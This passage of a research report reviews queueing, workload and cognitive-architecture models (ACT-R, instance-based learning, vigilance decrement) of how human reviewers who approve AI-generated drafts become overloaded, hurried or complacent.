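Switching between agents also takes time. Crandall and colleagues point out that a person returning to a robot needs a moment to work out its state. If a developer takes one minute to recall what an agent was doing, each review takes five minutes, and even the original formula gives five agents instead of six.

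Cummings and Mitchell measured waits in an experiment where 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft, with one of four levels of computer support. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%. Aircraft spent an average of 35 seconds waiting their turn, but 264 seconds waiting because the operator had not noticed that they needed attention.

One version of the software suggested ways to relieve busy periods in the schedule. Participants became so absorbed in these suggestions that they lost track of the aircraft, and the queues got longer. The prediction fell by 36% even in the most automated version, where the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

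With only three people at each level of support, these percentages are rough. If they applied to the coding agents, six would become between two and four. Gated review should prevent some of the delay, because an agent that stops and asks for approval is harder to overlook than an aircraft flying into danger. Waiting is also safer, since the output can't take effect until it is approved.

Some later simulations use recorded behaviour in place of averages. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, 2009) starts from a log of which vehicle the operator attended to at each moment and what every vehicle was doing. At each step, the simulation uses this log to set how long the operator takes to switch, which vehicle they choose, and how the vehicles behave with and without attention. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory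 Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that predictions improved when the delay from inattention depended on the operator's utilisation. A delay measured while an operator supervises two agents may therefore be wrong when they supervise five.

The number of machines one person can supervise depends on the machine and the task. Coventry University (2025) reports that one person could remotely supervise five automated road vehicles without being overwhelmed.

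### Effort as well as time

Two reviewers with the same utilisation may put in very different amounts of effort, because an hour of comparing dates is easier than an hour of assessing drug doses. Task-network simulation includes this effort in the calculation. One widely known tool, the US Army's Improved Performance Research Integration Tool (IMPRINT), represents a job as a network of tasks.

The analyst specifies what triggers each task, how long it takes and what follows it, then rates how much it demands of sight, hearing, thought, speech, touch, and fine and gross movement. As simulated time passes, IMPRINT combines the demands of all the tasks in progress into a workload score. IMPRINT draws on multiple resource theory, according to which two tasks interfere more if they need the same mental resource. So reading a draft while listening to a colleague should be easier than reading two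 texts at once.

*Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) used IMPRINT to study automation that takes over more or less of the work as demands on the operator change. In each of three experiments, 40 participants tracked a target, monitored systems, managed resources and answered radio calls in a simulation of flight tasks. In the IMPRINT model, tracking by hand had a demand score of 11.3, automatic tracking 1.7, and answering a radio call 16.9.

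Automatic tracking reduced participants' workload and improved their performance, but changing modes took effort. In the third experiment, conditions changed every five minutes, and participants' own ratings and pupil size indicated extra effort for up to 30 seconds around a change. Rowan added a task to the model to represent these changes, which raised the predicted average workload by 4% to 8%. A coding agent that alternates between acting alone and asking for approval may require similar effort from the developer.

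The model's predictions broadly rose and fell with the participants' ratings, which supports using IMPRINT to find the busiest moments of a job. But Rowan found no significant change in performance around the mode changes, so extra workload doesn't necessarily lead to missed errors. Fifteen of the 40 participants also failed to notice immediately that tracking was automatic, a kind of lapse that a task network leaves out unless the analyst adds it.

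Researchers usually measure perceived workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. Most researchers now add the six ratings without weighting them. No particular total marks overload, so the index is better for comparing versions of a task than for setting a limit.

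*Synthetic TLX* examines whether an AI agent can forecast these ratings before anyone does the task. Each of 162 participants did one of three tasks: writing an email based on an attachment, buying specified items from a mock online shop, or solving a mystery with the help of a chatbot. Everyone did a basic version, a more complex version and a badly presented version. An agent that ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the same tasks. It matched people best when the researchers told it to imagine being human and had it carry out the task before rating it. These are the average totals, out of 600, for that method:

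| Task | Version | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Basic | 288 | 57 |
| | More complex | 318 | 92 |
| | Badly presented | 308 | 112 |
| Online shop | Basic | 122 | 119 |
| | More complex | 158 | 185 |
| | Badly presented | 201 | 150 |
| Chatbot | Basic | 277 | 102 |
| | More complex | 345 | 138 |
| | Badly presented | 314 | 133 |

For the chatbot task, the correlation between the agent's ratings and people's was 0.834, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This probably overstates how well the agent rated difficulty, because the calculation pools all six scales. Simply rating computer work as mentally demanding and hardly physical would produce some of that correlation.

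The agent correctly rated both harder versions of each task as harder than the basic one. But it rated the complex shop as harder than the badly presented one, while people found the badly presented one harder. One likely reason is that the agent overlooked a nuisance in the badly presented shop, which showed product names only when the pointer was over them. For the email and chatbot tasks, its totals were between a fifth and about two-fifths of people's. A statistical correction narrowed the gap, but the researchers fitted and tested it on the same ratings.

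None of the tasks involved approving an AI's output. Such forecasts could help a hospital see whether a new feature makes its review screen more tiring, which is close to a use the paper recommends. But they would be a poor basis for limiting workload, because a physician who stops opening the patient's record will find the work easier and could give the same low rating as one with easy drafts.

### When reviewers speed up

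The queue formula assumes that a review takes just as long when fifty drafts are waiting as when none are, but people hurry when more work is waiting. KC and Terwiesch (2009) found in hospital data that when the load was heavier, staff moved patients faster and heart and chest surgery patients left hospital sooner. After long periods of overload, the work slowed down again and the quality of surgical care fell.

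Suppose 60 drafts an hour arrive for a reviewer who needs 81 seconds to check each one properly. The backlog should grow by about 15 drafts an hour. If the reviewer cuts each review to 55 seconds, they can complete 65 an hour and the backlog stops growing. Nearly all of the 26 seconds saved must come from reading, because deciding and clicking take only about 3 seconds. A reviewer who still reads the whole draft will read less than half of the source.

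Hurrying also makes utilisation look too low. If the reviewer spends 42 seconds on each of the 60 drafts, a manager will calculate 70% utilisation from the log, which is the recommended ceiling. Utilisation would be 135% if each draft got the 81 seconds that a proper check takes. Simulations based on logs of past reviews have the same weakness, because they use the length of hurried checks as the time a review needs.

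Patent examination offers evidence that less time means worse review. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of promotions that left examiners with fewer hours for each application. The examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

When reviewers hurry, the AI system can appear to have improved, because they miss more faulty drafts and so log fewer corrections. If 6 of the 60 drafts reviewed each hour are faulty, a reviewer who catches 90% of them corrects an average of 5.4 an hour and misses 0.6. If hurrying lowers the catch rate to 50%, the reviewer corrects an average of 3 and misses 3.

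An analyst can include hurrying in a simulation, but only with data on how it affects reviewers' work. In some of their simulations, Gao and colleagues had operators break off work on a robot after 30 seconds, and set the chance that an interrupted search produced no result at 60%. To set the equivalent figure for its own reviewers, a hospital would need to measure how their catch rate changes with the time per draft.

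Saturation is easier to see when people can't finish the work by skipping part of it. Suppose an AI system reports 5,000 flaws to software maintainers who can fix 50 a week. Each flaw stays on the list until they change the software to fix it, so the list would show a backlog of nearly two years. But a reviewer who approved 5,000 drafts unread, at about 3 seconds each, would finish in just over four hours, leaving no backlog.

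## Simulating what a reviewer learns and remembers

To show when and why a reviewer would stop reading the source, a model needs a memory and a way of learning from results. Cognitive architectures, which are general-purpose computer simulations of the mind, have both. One is ACT-R ("adaptive control of thought–rational"). Several models of reliance on automation build on the version described in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004). The analyst still writes the rules for a particular task, but ACT-R supplies the timing, memory and learning.

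### Buffers and rules

ACT-R divides the mind into modules, including ones for vision, the hands, the current goal and remembered facts. The modules work at the same time, but each passes on results through a buffer that holds only one item. For example, a reviewer sees the whole screen, but only the figure they are attending to reaches the visual buffer.

Skills take the form of if–then rules. ACT-R compares the contents of the buffers with the conditions of its rules, picks one rule that matches and carries out its action, which changes the buffers. This cycle takes about 50 milliseconds, and only one rule can act in each cycle. Part of a dose check might go like this:

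1. The goal buffer holds "compare the doses" and the visual buffer holds "20 milligrams", from the draft. A rule that matches both requests the patient's dose from memory.
2. The memory module finds "10 milligrams", which the reviewer read earlier, and puts it in its buffer.
3. Another rule matches because the figures differ, and it changes the goal to "correct the draft".

If the memory search fails, several rules may match. One might open the patient's record again, and another might approve the draft. ACT-R picks the rule with the highest utility:

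*U* = *PG* − *C*.

*P* is the estimated probability that the rule will achieve the goal, *G* is the value of the goal, and *C* is the cost, usually in time. *P* starts at a preset value and moves towards the share of past uses that succeeded. Utilities also vary at random, so a slightly weaker rule is sometimes chosen.

Suppose finishing a draft is worth 200 seconds of effort to the reviewer. A full check takes 81 seconds and always succeeds, so its utility is 200 − 81 = 119. Approving the draft unread takes 3 seconds. If the reviewer expects that to work half the time, its utility is 0.5 × 200 − 3 = 97, so the reviewer usually checks. Once the estimate passes 61%, approving unread has the higher utility. If the starting estimate of 50% counts as much as ten experiences, three approvals without trouble raise it past 61%.

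Anderson and colleagues applied this mechanism to an experiment in which people guessed which of two buttons would light up. When one button lit up 90% of the time, the rule for guessing that button gained utility as its successes accumulated. In this simple form, however, the mechanism counts an old success as much as a recent one.

### How memories fade

ACT-R gives each remembered fact an activation, which determines how easily a person can recall it. Leaving aside a boost for facts linked to whatever the person is attending to, the equation is

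activation = ln(*t*₁⁻ᵈ + *t*₂⁻ᵈ + … + *t*ₙ⁻ᵈ) + noise,

where each *t* is the time since one use of the fact and *d* is the rate of decay, normally 0.5. Frequent use adds terms to the sum, and recent use makes them larger. The person recalls the fact only if its activation is above a threshold. With noise of size *s*, the chance of that is

1 / (1 + e^(−(activation − threshold)/*s*)),

with the activation taken before noise.

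If a reviewer looked up the maximum dose of a drug once, ten minutes ago, the memory's activation is ln(600⁻⁰·⁵) = −3.2, with time in seconds. With a threshold of −3 and the typical *s* of 0.4, the chance of recall is 38% now and 5% an hour later. If the reviewer had also looked up the dose one hour and two hours ago, the chance would be 70% now and 32% an hour later. The threshold of −3 is only an illustration, as Anderson and colleagues report that the threshold has varied substantially from model to model.

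Relying on memory saves the reviewer a lot of time, at the risk of a wrong or missing fact. Successfully recalling a fact right at the threshold takes about 0.35 seconds, while reading the source passage in the 81-second example took 45 seconds.

GOMS has no counterpart to any of this. A reviewer simulated in ACT-R can forget, guess, and change methods because of what happened earlier in the shift.

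### Learning from individual cases

Most ACT-R models of reliance on automation use instance-based learning, a theory that Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere (2003) set out in *Instance-based learning in dynamic decision making*. Each time people make a decision, they store the situation, the choice and the outcome together as an instance. When a similar situation comes up, they estimate the outcome of each option by averaging the outcomes they remember for it, and choose the option with the best average.

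The average gives more weight to memories with higher activation and to those that resemble the current situation. *Toward Adaptive Trust Management for Human-Automation Teaming* (Dong, Fang and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the weights in a model of train dispatchers who receive advice from software. In its simplest setting, and without noise, an instance that happened once, a time *t* ago, gets a weight proportional to 1/√*t*. A decision from one minute ago therefore counts twice as much as one from four minutes ago.

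### A reviewer who stops checking

A reviewer might get a draft every two minutes and want to spend as little time as possible on each. A full check takes 81 seconds, but this reviewer has approved the last 20 drafts unread. The first 19 were sound and took 3 seconds each. The twentieth was wrong. The reviewer found out at once and will remember it as taking 15 minutes because of the complaints and corrections.

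When the next draft arrives, the bad one is two minutes old and the others are between 4 and 40 minutes old. The bad draft has 13% of the total weight, so the expected cost of approving unread is 0.13 × 900 + 0.87 × 3, or about 121 seconds. That is more than 81, and the reviewer checks. As time passes, the ages of the 20 memories become more alike and the bad draft loses its extra weight:

| Time since the bad draft | Its share of the weight | Expected cost of approving unread | Choice |
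|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 13% | 121 s | Check |
| 6 minutes | 9% | 85 s | Check |
| 8 minutes | 8% | 78 s | Approve unread |
| 1 hour | 6% | 54 s | Approve unread |

The reviewer checks three drafts and then goes back to approving. This change comes entirely from the averaging and the fading of one bad memory, since the model has no rule that makes the reviewer trust the AI system after a run of good drafts. Going back to approving is also reasonable for someone who counts only their own time. It becomes complacency because the outcomes the reviewer remembers don't include the harm to a patient that would justify the check.

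The result depends on two of the analyst's choices, one of which is what counts as a similar situation. Suppose the bad draft was about a dose and the 19 good ones were about appointments. With the standard penalty for a complete mismatch, a memory of the other kind of draft gets 37% of its normal weight. The reviewer now approves appointment drafts unread straight away, but expects to lose 292 × 900 ÷ 1,000 seconds plus a little, or about 265 seconds, by approving a dose draft unread. That figure never falls below 115 seconds as the memories age, so the reviewer keeps checking doses.

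The other choice is what the reviewer finds out. If nobody complains about the bad draft, the reviewer remembers it as another success that took 3 seconds and has no reason to check again. Even catching an error can make checking seem less worthwhile, because the repair adds about 21 seconds to the time the reviewer remembers.

### An unreliable assistant in a drone search

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) uses a model of this kind to study when people rely on an automated assistant. Participants looked for a red circle in overhead drone images. Before each search they chose a helper, who then showed them an arrow. The assistant's arrow appeared at once but pointed the right way in only 70% of trials, while a human commander's was always right but took five seconds to appear. A reviewer faces a similar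 choice between accepting a draft immediately and spending time on a more reliable source.

The assistant was wrong whenever its data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor. As a hint, the screen showed participants only the age of the data, only the number of sensors, both as text, or both as a graphic. Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues (2020), who first presented the model in *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, report that 16 people each completed 572 trials across these four conditions.

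The simulated participant stored the hints, the choice of helper, whether the assistant was right and how long the search took. On each trial it chose the helper with the shorter expected search time. If it chose the assistant, it estimated whether the arrow would be right before following it. Blaha and colleagues deliberately left out any separate mechanism for trust. They kept ACT-R's standard parameters but started the simulation with three made-up memories: a quick success with the assistant, a slow failure with it, and a search of medium length with the commander.

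After each condition, participants estimated how often the assistant had been right. The model's estimate came from averaging over all its memories:

| Hints shown | People's estimate | Model's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of data | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Number of sensors | 74% | 80% | 70% |
| Both, as text | 82% | 80% | 70% |
| Both, as a graphic | 80% | 81% | 70% |

Both overestimated the assistant, probably because they tended to choose it when the hints were good, so their memories came from its better trials. Physicians who open the record only for drafts that look doubtful would mostly remember the bad drafts and so underestimate the AI.

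The model also chose the assistant about as accurately as people did, but it was less accurate in choosing the commander. With only one hint on the screen, the assistant would have failed in about half of the trials in which the model chose the commander, and people judged these cases better. Blaha and colleagues suggest that people carried over what they had learned in other conditions, which the model could not do.

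### What happened when reliability changed

Lebiere and colleagues then changed how reliable the helpers were and ran the simulation again. In one version, extra failures spread across the session lowered the assistant's reliability from 70% to about 63%. In another, the same number of extra failures all fell in the first third. The table gives the share of trials in which the model chose the commander:

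| Change | Age only | Sensors only | Both hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 32% | 19% |
| Assistant fails more often throughout | 40% | 40% | 27% |
| Assistant fails more often in the first third | 49% | 49% | 34% |
| Assistant fails less often in the first third | 16% | 22% | 13% |
| Commander fails in the first third | 10% | 15% | 10% |

Failures in the middle third had much the same effect as failures spread throughout, so early failures mattered because of their timing, not because they were close together. Early on, the model had few good memories of the assistant, and each time it turned to the commander, it missed a chance to record the assistant succeeding.

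The fourth row is the most relevant to gated review. After an unusually good start, the model kept choosing the assistant in cases where it was likely to fail. If people behave the same way and a hospital introduces AI drafts with a month of easy messages, its physicians could check too little when harder ones arrive.

This is still a prediction, because Lebiere and colleagues did not test these changes on people. The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of early failures. According to the text, they lowered the model's estimate of the assistant's reliability, but the published ratings with early failures are slightly higher than those without any change.

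Participants in the drone task always learned when they had followed a wrong arrow, because it vanished when they reached the false location, but a physician who approves a wrong draft may never hear about it. Drone users who avoided the assistant stopped learning that it was often right. Reviewers in gated review who stop checking lose the opposite information, that the system is sometimes wrong, so their trust could last much longer than the drone model implies.

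### Moving work between people

ACT-R can also estimate how hard a person is working from how busy each module is. Stevens, Fisher and Frame (2023), in *A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation*, wanted to use such estimates in software that moves tasks between team members before performance drops. They modeled an invented surveillance job in which the participant does four things: waits for a target such as a black Q, looks for it among other letters, listens for it on noisy radio channels, and decides whether to act. The right decision depends on whether the two searches agreed and whether confidence in the information is high or low.

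The model goes through the same steps. At the end it tries to recall the decision rule for that combination, and if the rule's activation is below the threshold, it guesses. A reviewer could make the same kind of error, for example by forgetting which patients need a lower dose.

Eight people did an easy version and a hard version for 30 minutes each. The model correctly reproduced the order of the four parts by accuracy and by speed. It also predicted slower responses in the hard version, as Stevens and colleagues found. Its workload estimates peaked briefly during the visual search and the decision, and stayed high for longer during the harder radio search. A manager could use these estimates to decide which part to hand to someone else.

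The evidence for the workload estimates is weak. The model predicted a higher load in the hard version (1.06) than in the easy one (0.87), but participants' average ratings were almost the same, at 59.0 for hard and 60.1 for easy. Stevens and colleagues describe this as a slight trend in the predicted direction, although the printed average is slightly higher for the easy version. They call the results preliminary. They also suggest moving tasks before fatigue sets in, which would require one of the ACT-R models that include fatigue.

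Even a good model of the worker may not be good enough for such software. *Using cognitive agents to design dynamic task allocation systems* (Fisher, Frame and Stevens, 2021) simulated teams of two workers whose accuracy depended on their workload in different ways. The software did best when its assumptions about the workers were correct. When the assumptions were wrong, versions with more complex ones often did worse than a version that treated each worker's accuracy as constant. With workers who tired and recovered, every version did about as well as assigning tasks at random. A hospital that doesn't know how its physicians respond to workload may therefore be better off with a simple model.

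### Models from 2026

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) uses ACT-R's account of memory to simulate what people retain after practising with an AI assistant. The assistant judges whether evidence supports a claim, and the person may check the evidence before reading a correct explanation from another source. The person's estimate of the assistant's reliability is a weighted average of what they were told and what they have seen. For example, if they were told that the assistant is right 90% of the time and give that statement the weight of ten verdicts, they will estimate its reliability at (9 + 30)/40 = 97.5% after seeing 30 correct verdicts.

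The simulated people checked 16% of claims when the assistant was always right and they knew it, 40% when they had been warned of errors but the assistant made none, and 57% when it did make errors. When they could not answer without checking, they checked every claim. Each check strengthened their memory of the rule for judging that kind of evidence, so those who checked more also did better without the assistant 90 days later. A reviewer who stops checking might also get worse at checking.

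These percentages are not evidence of how often people check. Trattner assumes that people check less as perceived reliability rises, whereas the drone model derives reliance from stored outcomes. The simulation also uses no human data.

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, doesn't use ACT-R but includes the missing feedback. Each of 400 simulated users repeatedly works alone, accepts an AI answer unchecked, or verifies it. Only those who verify learn whether the answer was right, while the others get a weaker and overly favourable impression. When users could also see colleagues accepting answers unchecked, which made them more inclined to do the same, a measure of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Making verification visible reversed the effect. Biswas presents the model as a way to study mechanisms, not as a forecast, but it raises the possibility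 that complacency spreads through a team, which a model of a single reviewer would miss.

Researchers have also compared instance-based learning with how people use AI explanations. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked people to predict an AI system's classifications, such as whether it would label a wine high or low quality based on five attributes. They first had 20 students think aloud, then built a memory-based model of each strategy they observed. Some students ignored the wine's attributes and learned only which importance scores went with which answer. The models matched people's decisions better than standard machine-learning substitutes did. But participants predicted the AI system's answer, whereas a reviewer has to judge whether that answer is right.

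### From arrows to documents

A simulated reviewer could therefore plausibly become complacent through experience, without an analyst writing complacency in. Predicting how many checks a real reviewer will skip is much harder. *Cognitive Models and the Instance-Based Learning Tool* notes that modellers have considerable freedom to choose the parameters and mechanisms that fit an ACT-R model to human data. Stevens and colleagues set the retrieval threshold, the noise and the starting strength of memories, then compared the model with the same eight people whose data they had fitted. Lebiere and colleagues had less freedom because they kept the standard parameters, but they too developed their model on the data it reproduced. Blaha and colleagues say it is unclear whether it would work in less controlled settings, where the organisation and differences between people matter more.

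Checking whether a document is true is harder to simulate than the drone task. Each situation in that task consisted of one or two numbers, so it was easy to say how similar two situations were. Two letters to patients can differ in hundreds of ways, and the dose example shows that the choice of which differences count can determine whether the simulated reviewer checks at all. ACT-R's visual module covers shifts of attention and the time needed to identify an object, but it doesn't include an understanding of medicine. Neither do other models such as SEEV, which predicts where people look from salience, effort, expectancy and value. If an analyst labels a draft as faulty and lets the simulated reviewer detect the label, the analyst is assuming the catch rate for the drafts that the reviewer reads rather than deriving it from the simulation.

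A fairer test would leave that part out and predict only whether the reviewer opens the source. A hospital could log which records its physicians open during their first month with AI drafts, fit the model to those logs, and predict the second month before it begins. It would also have to compare the model with a simpler forecast, such as each physician continuing to open records at the same rate. If the instance-based model did no better, its account of memory would add nothing to the hospital's staffing plan.

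## How attention declines during a shift

Reviewers can still miss errors late in a long session, even if they open the source for every draft. If this decline in attention, called the vigilance decrement, lowered the share of errors caught by a known amount each hour, an analyst could add it to a simulation and work out the longest safe shift.

### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why radar operators in British military aircraft were missing German submarines. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe how he recreated the operators' working conditions in a laboratory. Instead of a radar screen, participants watched a six-inch pointer that moved one step a second round a blank white face. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, reports that in the experiment, published in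 1948, the pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, about once in every hundred movements. Participants had to report each skip.

Detection fell by about 10% after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. People who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered fully. Other laboratories found similar declines. Klein and Feltmate reproduce three sets of results from sessions of up to two hours. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

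Some of Mackworth's participants had to listen for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Their performance rose sharply when it arrived, although waiting for it had made them worse overall. Warning other participants to expect more signals at a certain time had no effect. The call may therefore have helped by interrupting the task, regardless of what the caller said. Klein and Feltmate class it as an interruption, and note that telling people how well they were doing also reduced or removed the decline.

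### Hits, false alarms and the cutoff

People who begin to report fewer signals may have become worse at noticing them, or only less willing to report them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began to apply to vigilance in the early 1960s, distinguishes these two possibilities.

Suppose reading a draft makes a reviewer suspicious to some degree. Faulty drafts arouse more suspicion on average, but the amount varies from draft to draft, so some sound drafts look worse than some faulty ones. The reviewer flags a draft if their suspicion is above a cutoff. Flagging a faulty draft is a hit, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm. The hit rate is therefore the same as the catch rate.

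Sensitivity, written *d*′, is how far apart the average faulty draft and the average sound draft are, in standard deviations of suspicion. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of draft,

hit rate = Φ(*d*′ − *c*) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−*c*),

where *c* is the cutoff, measured from the average sound draft, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*.

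There is also a possibility outside the standard theory, which is that attention sometimes lapses altogether. A reviewer whose mind is elsewhere responds without regard to the draft, and in gated review that probably means approving it. The table shows how each kind of change could reduce the same reviewer's catch rate from 84% to 69%:

| Change | Sensitivity | Cutoff | Drafts lost to lapses | Catch rate | False alarms |
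|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0% | 84% | 16% |
| Higher cutoff | 2 | 1.5 | 0% | 69% | 7% |
| Lower sensitivity | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 69% | 31% |
| Lapses | 2 | 1 | 18% | 69% | 13% |

A hospital that counts only missed errors would see the same decline in all three cases. False alarms can help distinguish a reviewer who has become more reluctant to object from one who has become less able to tell good drafts from bad. But lapses reduce both hits and false alarms, so, as Klein and Feltmate point out, they are hard to distinguish from a higher cutoff combined with lower sensitivity.

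### Three explanations

One explanation is that people adapt to how rare the signals are. If 20 out of 1,000 drafts are faulty, the reviewer in the first row of the table misses about 3 and wrongly flags about 156. With the higher cutoff, they miss about 6 and wrongly flag about 65. The change cuts their total mistakes by more than half, so it makes sense if all mistakes are equally bad, but not if a missed error can harm a patient and a false alarm adds a minute of work.

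Baddeley and Colquhoun's 1969 experiment, which Klein and Feltmate describe, supports this account. Every two seconds, people saw a row of six disks and had to report whether one was slightly larger. Over the session, their cutoff for reporting one rose, particularly when larger disks were rare, but their sensitivity did not change.

Resource depletion theory holds instead that monitoring is hard mental work and uses up a limited capacity for processing information, which then needs rest to recover. This predicts a loss of sensitivity, which several experiments have found, mostly when events come quickly and each requires a lot of processing. The theory also explains why a break helps. It explains less well why Mackworth's telephone call helped, since the call gave people no time to rest.

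In resource control theory, people keep their full capacity but direct less of it to the task as their thoughts drift. This fits the telephone call better, since an interruption can bring attention back at once. But the drift can be deliberate or accidental, so the theory can't easily be used to predict when it will start.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Reviewers with depleted mental resources need rest, while those whose minds wander may need only a change of activity. Reviewers who have adapted to rare errors will return to the same cutoff after a break unless errors become more common or missing them has worse consequences.

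### Separating the causes

Researchers tell the causes apart by varying the signal's strength and plotting how often people report it, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. A higher cutoff moves the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it flatter. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because people who aren't attending miss even obvious signals.

*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) compared such curves from the beginning and end of a visual task performed by 99 young adults. It found evidence of all three changes: a higher cutoff, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses.

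The loss of sensitivity that McCarley and Yamani found may have come from their particular task. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, reanalysed data from 553 people who did a different task. They found clear changes in the cutoff and the lapse rate, but not in sensitivity. They suggest that McCarley and Yamani's participants had to compare each signal with a remembered standard, and that their memory of it became less accurate. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* also attributes a clear fall in detection to a more cautious cutoff, lapses and a change in how people guess, and not to a change in sensitivity.

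If reviewers lose accuracy because they rely on memory, such as when they check doses against a figure they read an hour ago, keeping the record on screen may prevent that loss. It would not prevent lapses in attention, which appear in all three studies.

### Microlapses in ACT-R

Klein and Feltmate think theories of vigilance should be explicit enough to run on a computer. Resource depletion theory is not that explicit. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025), presented to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, calls it the most popular account but qualitative and vague at best. The most developed computational alternative uses ACT-R, a cognitive architecture that selects among competing rules in cycles of about 50 milliseconds.

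The idea came from research on sleep. *Sleep Deprivation and Sustained Attention Performance* (Gunzelmann, Gross and colleagues, 2009) modelled 13 men who stayed awake for 88 hours and took a ten-minute reaction test every two hours. As the men tired, their reactions became slower and more erratic, and sometimes they failed to respond for 30 seconds. In the model, fatigue lowers the utilities of the rules. If no rule's utility reaches a threshold, the model does nothing for that cycle, which is called a microlapse. One microlapse is too short to notice, but several in a row produce a slow reaction.

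Veksler and Gunzelmann (2018), in *Functional Equivalence of Sleep Loss and Time on Task Effects in Sustained Attention*, applied the same mechanism to time on task. After *t* minutes, the utility of a rule is

*U* = *υ* × *λ*ᴺ × (1 + *t*)^*ρ*,

where *υ* is its initial utility, *N* is the number of microlapses so far in the current run, *λ* is a penalty for each one, and *ρ* is a negative number that sets how fast utility declines. The threshold declines too:

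threshold = *τ* × (1 + *t*)^*κ*,

where *τ* is its initial value and *κ* is also negative. The falling threshold represents the extra effort people make to keep going. It lets weaker rules act, including wrong ones, so a tired person sometimes responds before there is anything to respond to.

Veksler and Gunzelmann used *λ* = 0.98, *ρ* = −0.05 and *κ* = −0.01. After 30 minutes, a rule's utility is 16% lower and the threshold only 3% lower. To see what that does, suppose that the utility starts at 3 and the threshold at 2, and that random noise of size 0.25 affects the utility. The chance that the rule fails to act in a given cycle is

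1 / (1 + e^((*U* − threshold)/0.25)),

which is 1.8% at the start and 8.5% after 30 minutes. Once one microlapse has occurred, the chance of another is 10.2%.

The model was tested on data from 20 people who took the reaction test for 35 minutes instead of ten. A counter appeared on the screen at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, and they pressed a button each time. According to *Hybrid framework of fatigue* (2024), the share of reactions slower than half a second rose from 1% early in the test to over 5% at the end, and the model matched this closely. Veksler and Gunzelmann then used the same mechanism to reproduce existing data from Mackworth's clock task.

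In *No Evidence That Sleep Deprivation Effects and the Vigilance Decrement Are Functionally Equivalent*, Altmann (2018) objected that data like these hardly constrain the theory, and that the modelling, if anything, suggests separate mechanisms for sleep loss and time on task. Gunzelmann and Veksler (2018) rejected this in *Further Evidence That Sleep Deprivation Effects and the Vigilance Decrement Are Functionally Equivalent* and offered more support for their account. Altmann's first objection still matters, because many mechanisms could make slow reactions more common over half an hour.

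### Where the microlapse model fits poorly

*A Unified Model of Fatigue in a Cognitive Architecture* (Khosroshahi, Salvucci and colleagues, 2019) first combined the effects of sleep loss and time on task by multiplying them, but no single set of parameters worked throughout the period without sleep. Parameters that gave a realistic number of slow reactions on the first day almost never produced the 30-second failures that people had later, and those that produced enough of these failures made the model far too slow on the first day.

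Adding the two effects worked better. For the 35-minute test, the new model, which had seven adjustable parameters, accounted for 85% of the variation in typical reaction time between five-minute blocks, but only 53% of the variation in the number of slow reactions. It overestimated that number in the middle of the test. Slow reactions are the closest thing in this test to a reviewer's lapse, so the 53% figure is more relevant to simulating reviewers.

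The parameters also change from study to study. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* fitted the earlier time-on-task model to 34 people taking a ten-minute test and obtained a *ρ* of −0.20 and a *κ* of −0.15. These values lower a rule's utility by 38% after ten minutes, compared with 11% under Veksler and Gunzelmann's values. The paper suggests that a shorter test may need larger penalties.

The length of the test is unlikely to be the whole reason. In *Modeling Short-term Fatigue Decrements in the Successive/Simultaneous Discrimination Task*, Curley and Morris fitted the model to a task of about 45 minutes and also got values close to −0.2. An analyst forecasting a two-hour review session would have to choose between penalties that differ by a factor of four, with no data on reviewers to settle the choice.

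Curley and Morris's 24 participants judged 1,600 pairs of lines, each shown for 150 milliseconds. In one version they only compared the two lines, and in the other they also had to remember a target length. Accuracy fell from 91% in the first quarter to 89% in the rest, and a model with fatigue fitted the data better than one without. Having to remember a length did not make the decline steeper, which counts against resource depletion. It also gives some reason to doubt that a fading memory reduces sensitivity, although remembering one of two lengths may have been too easy to show the effect.

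*Hybrid framework of fatigue* improved the fit by replacing the steady decline with each person's brain activity, measured on every trial. This may help explain fatigue, but it can't help a hospital plan, because the measurements exist only after the person has done the work.

A larger problem for simulating gated review is that microlapses mostly delay the reviewer. If an 81-second review consisted entirely of ACT-R cycles, raising the failure rate from 1.8% to 8.5% would lengthen it by about 6 seconds. The draft would still be there after a lapse, whereas the pointer on Mackworth's clock would have moved on. To predict missed errors in a document, the model must sometimes apply the wrong rule, such as one that approves the draft before the reviewer has compared the doses. Curley and Morris model errors this way, but in a task that uses lines of two possible lengths.

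### Monitoring numbers

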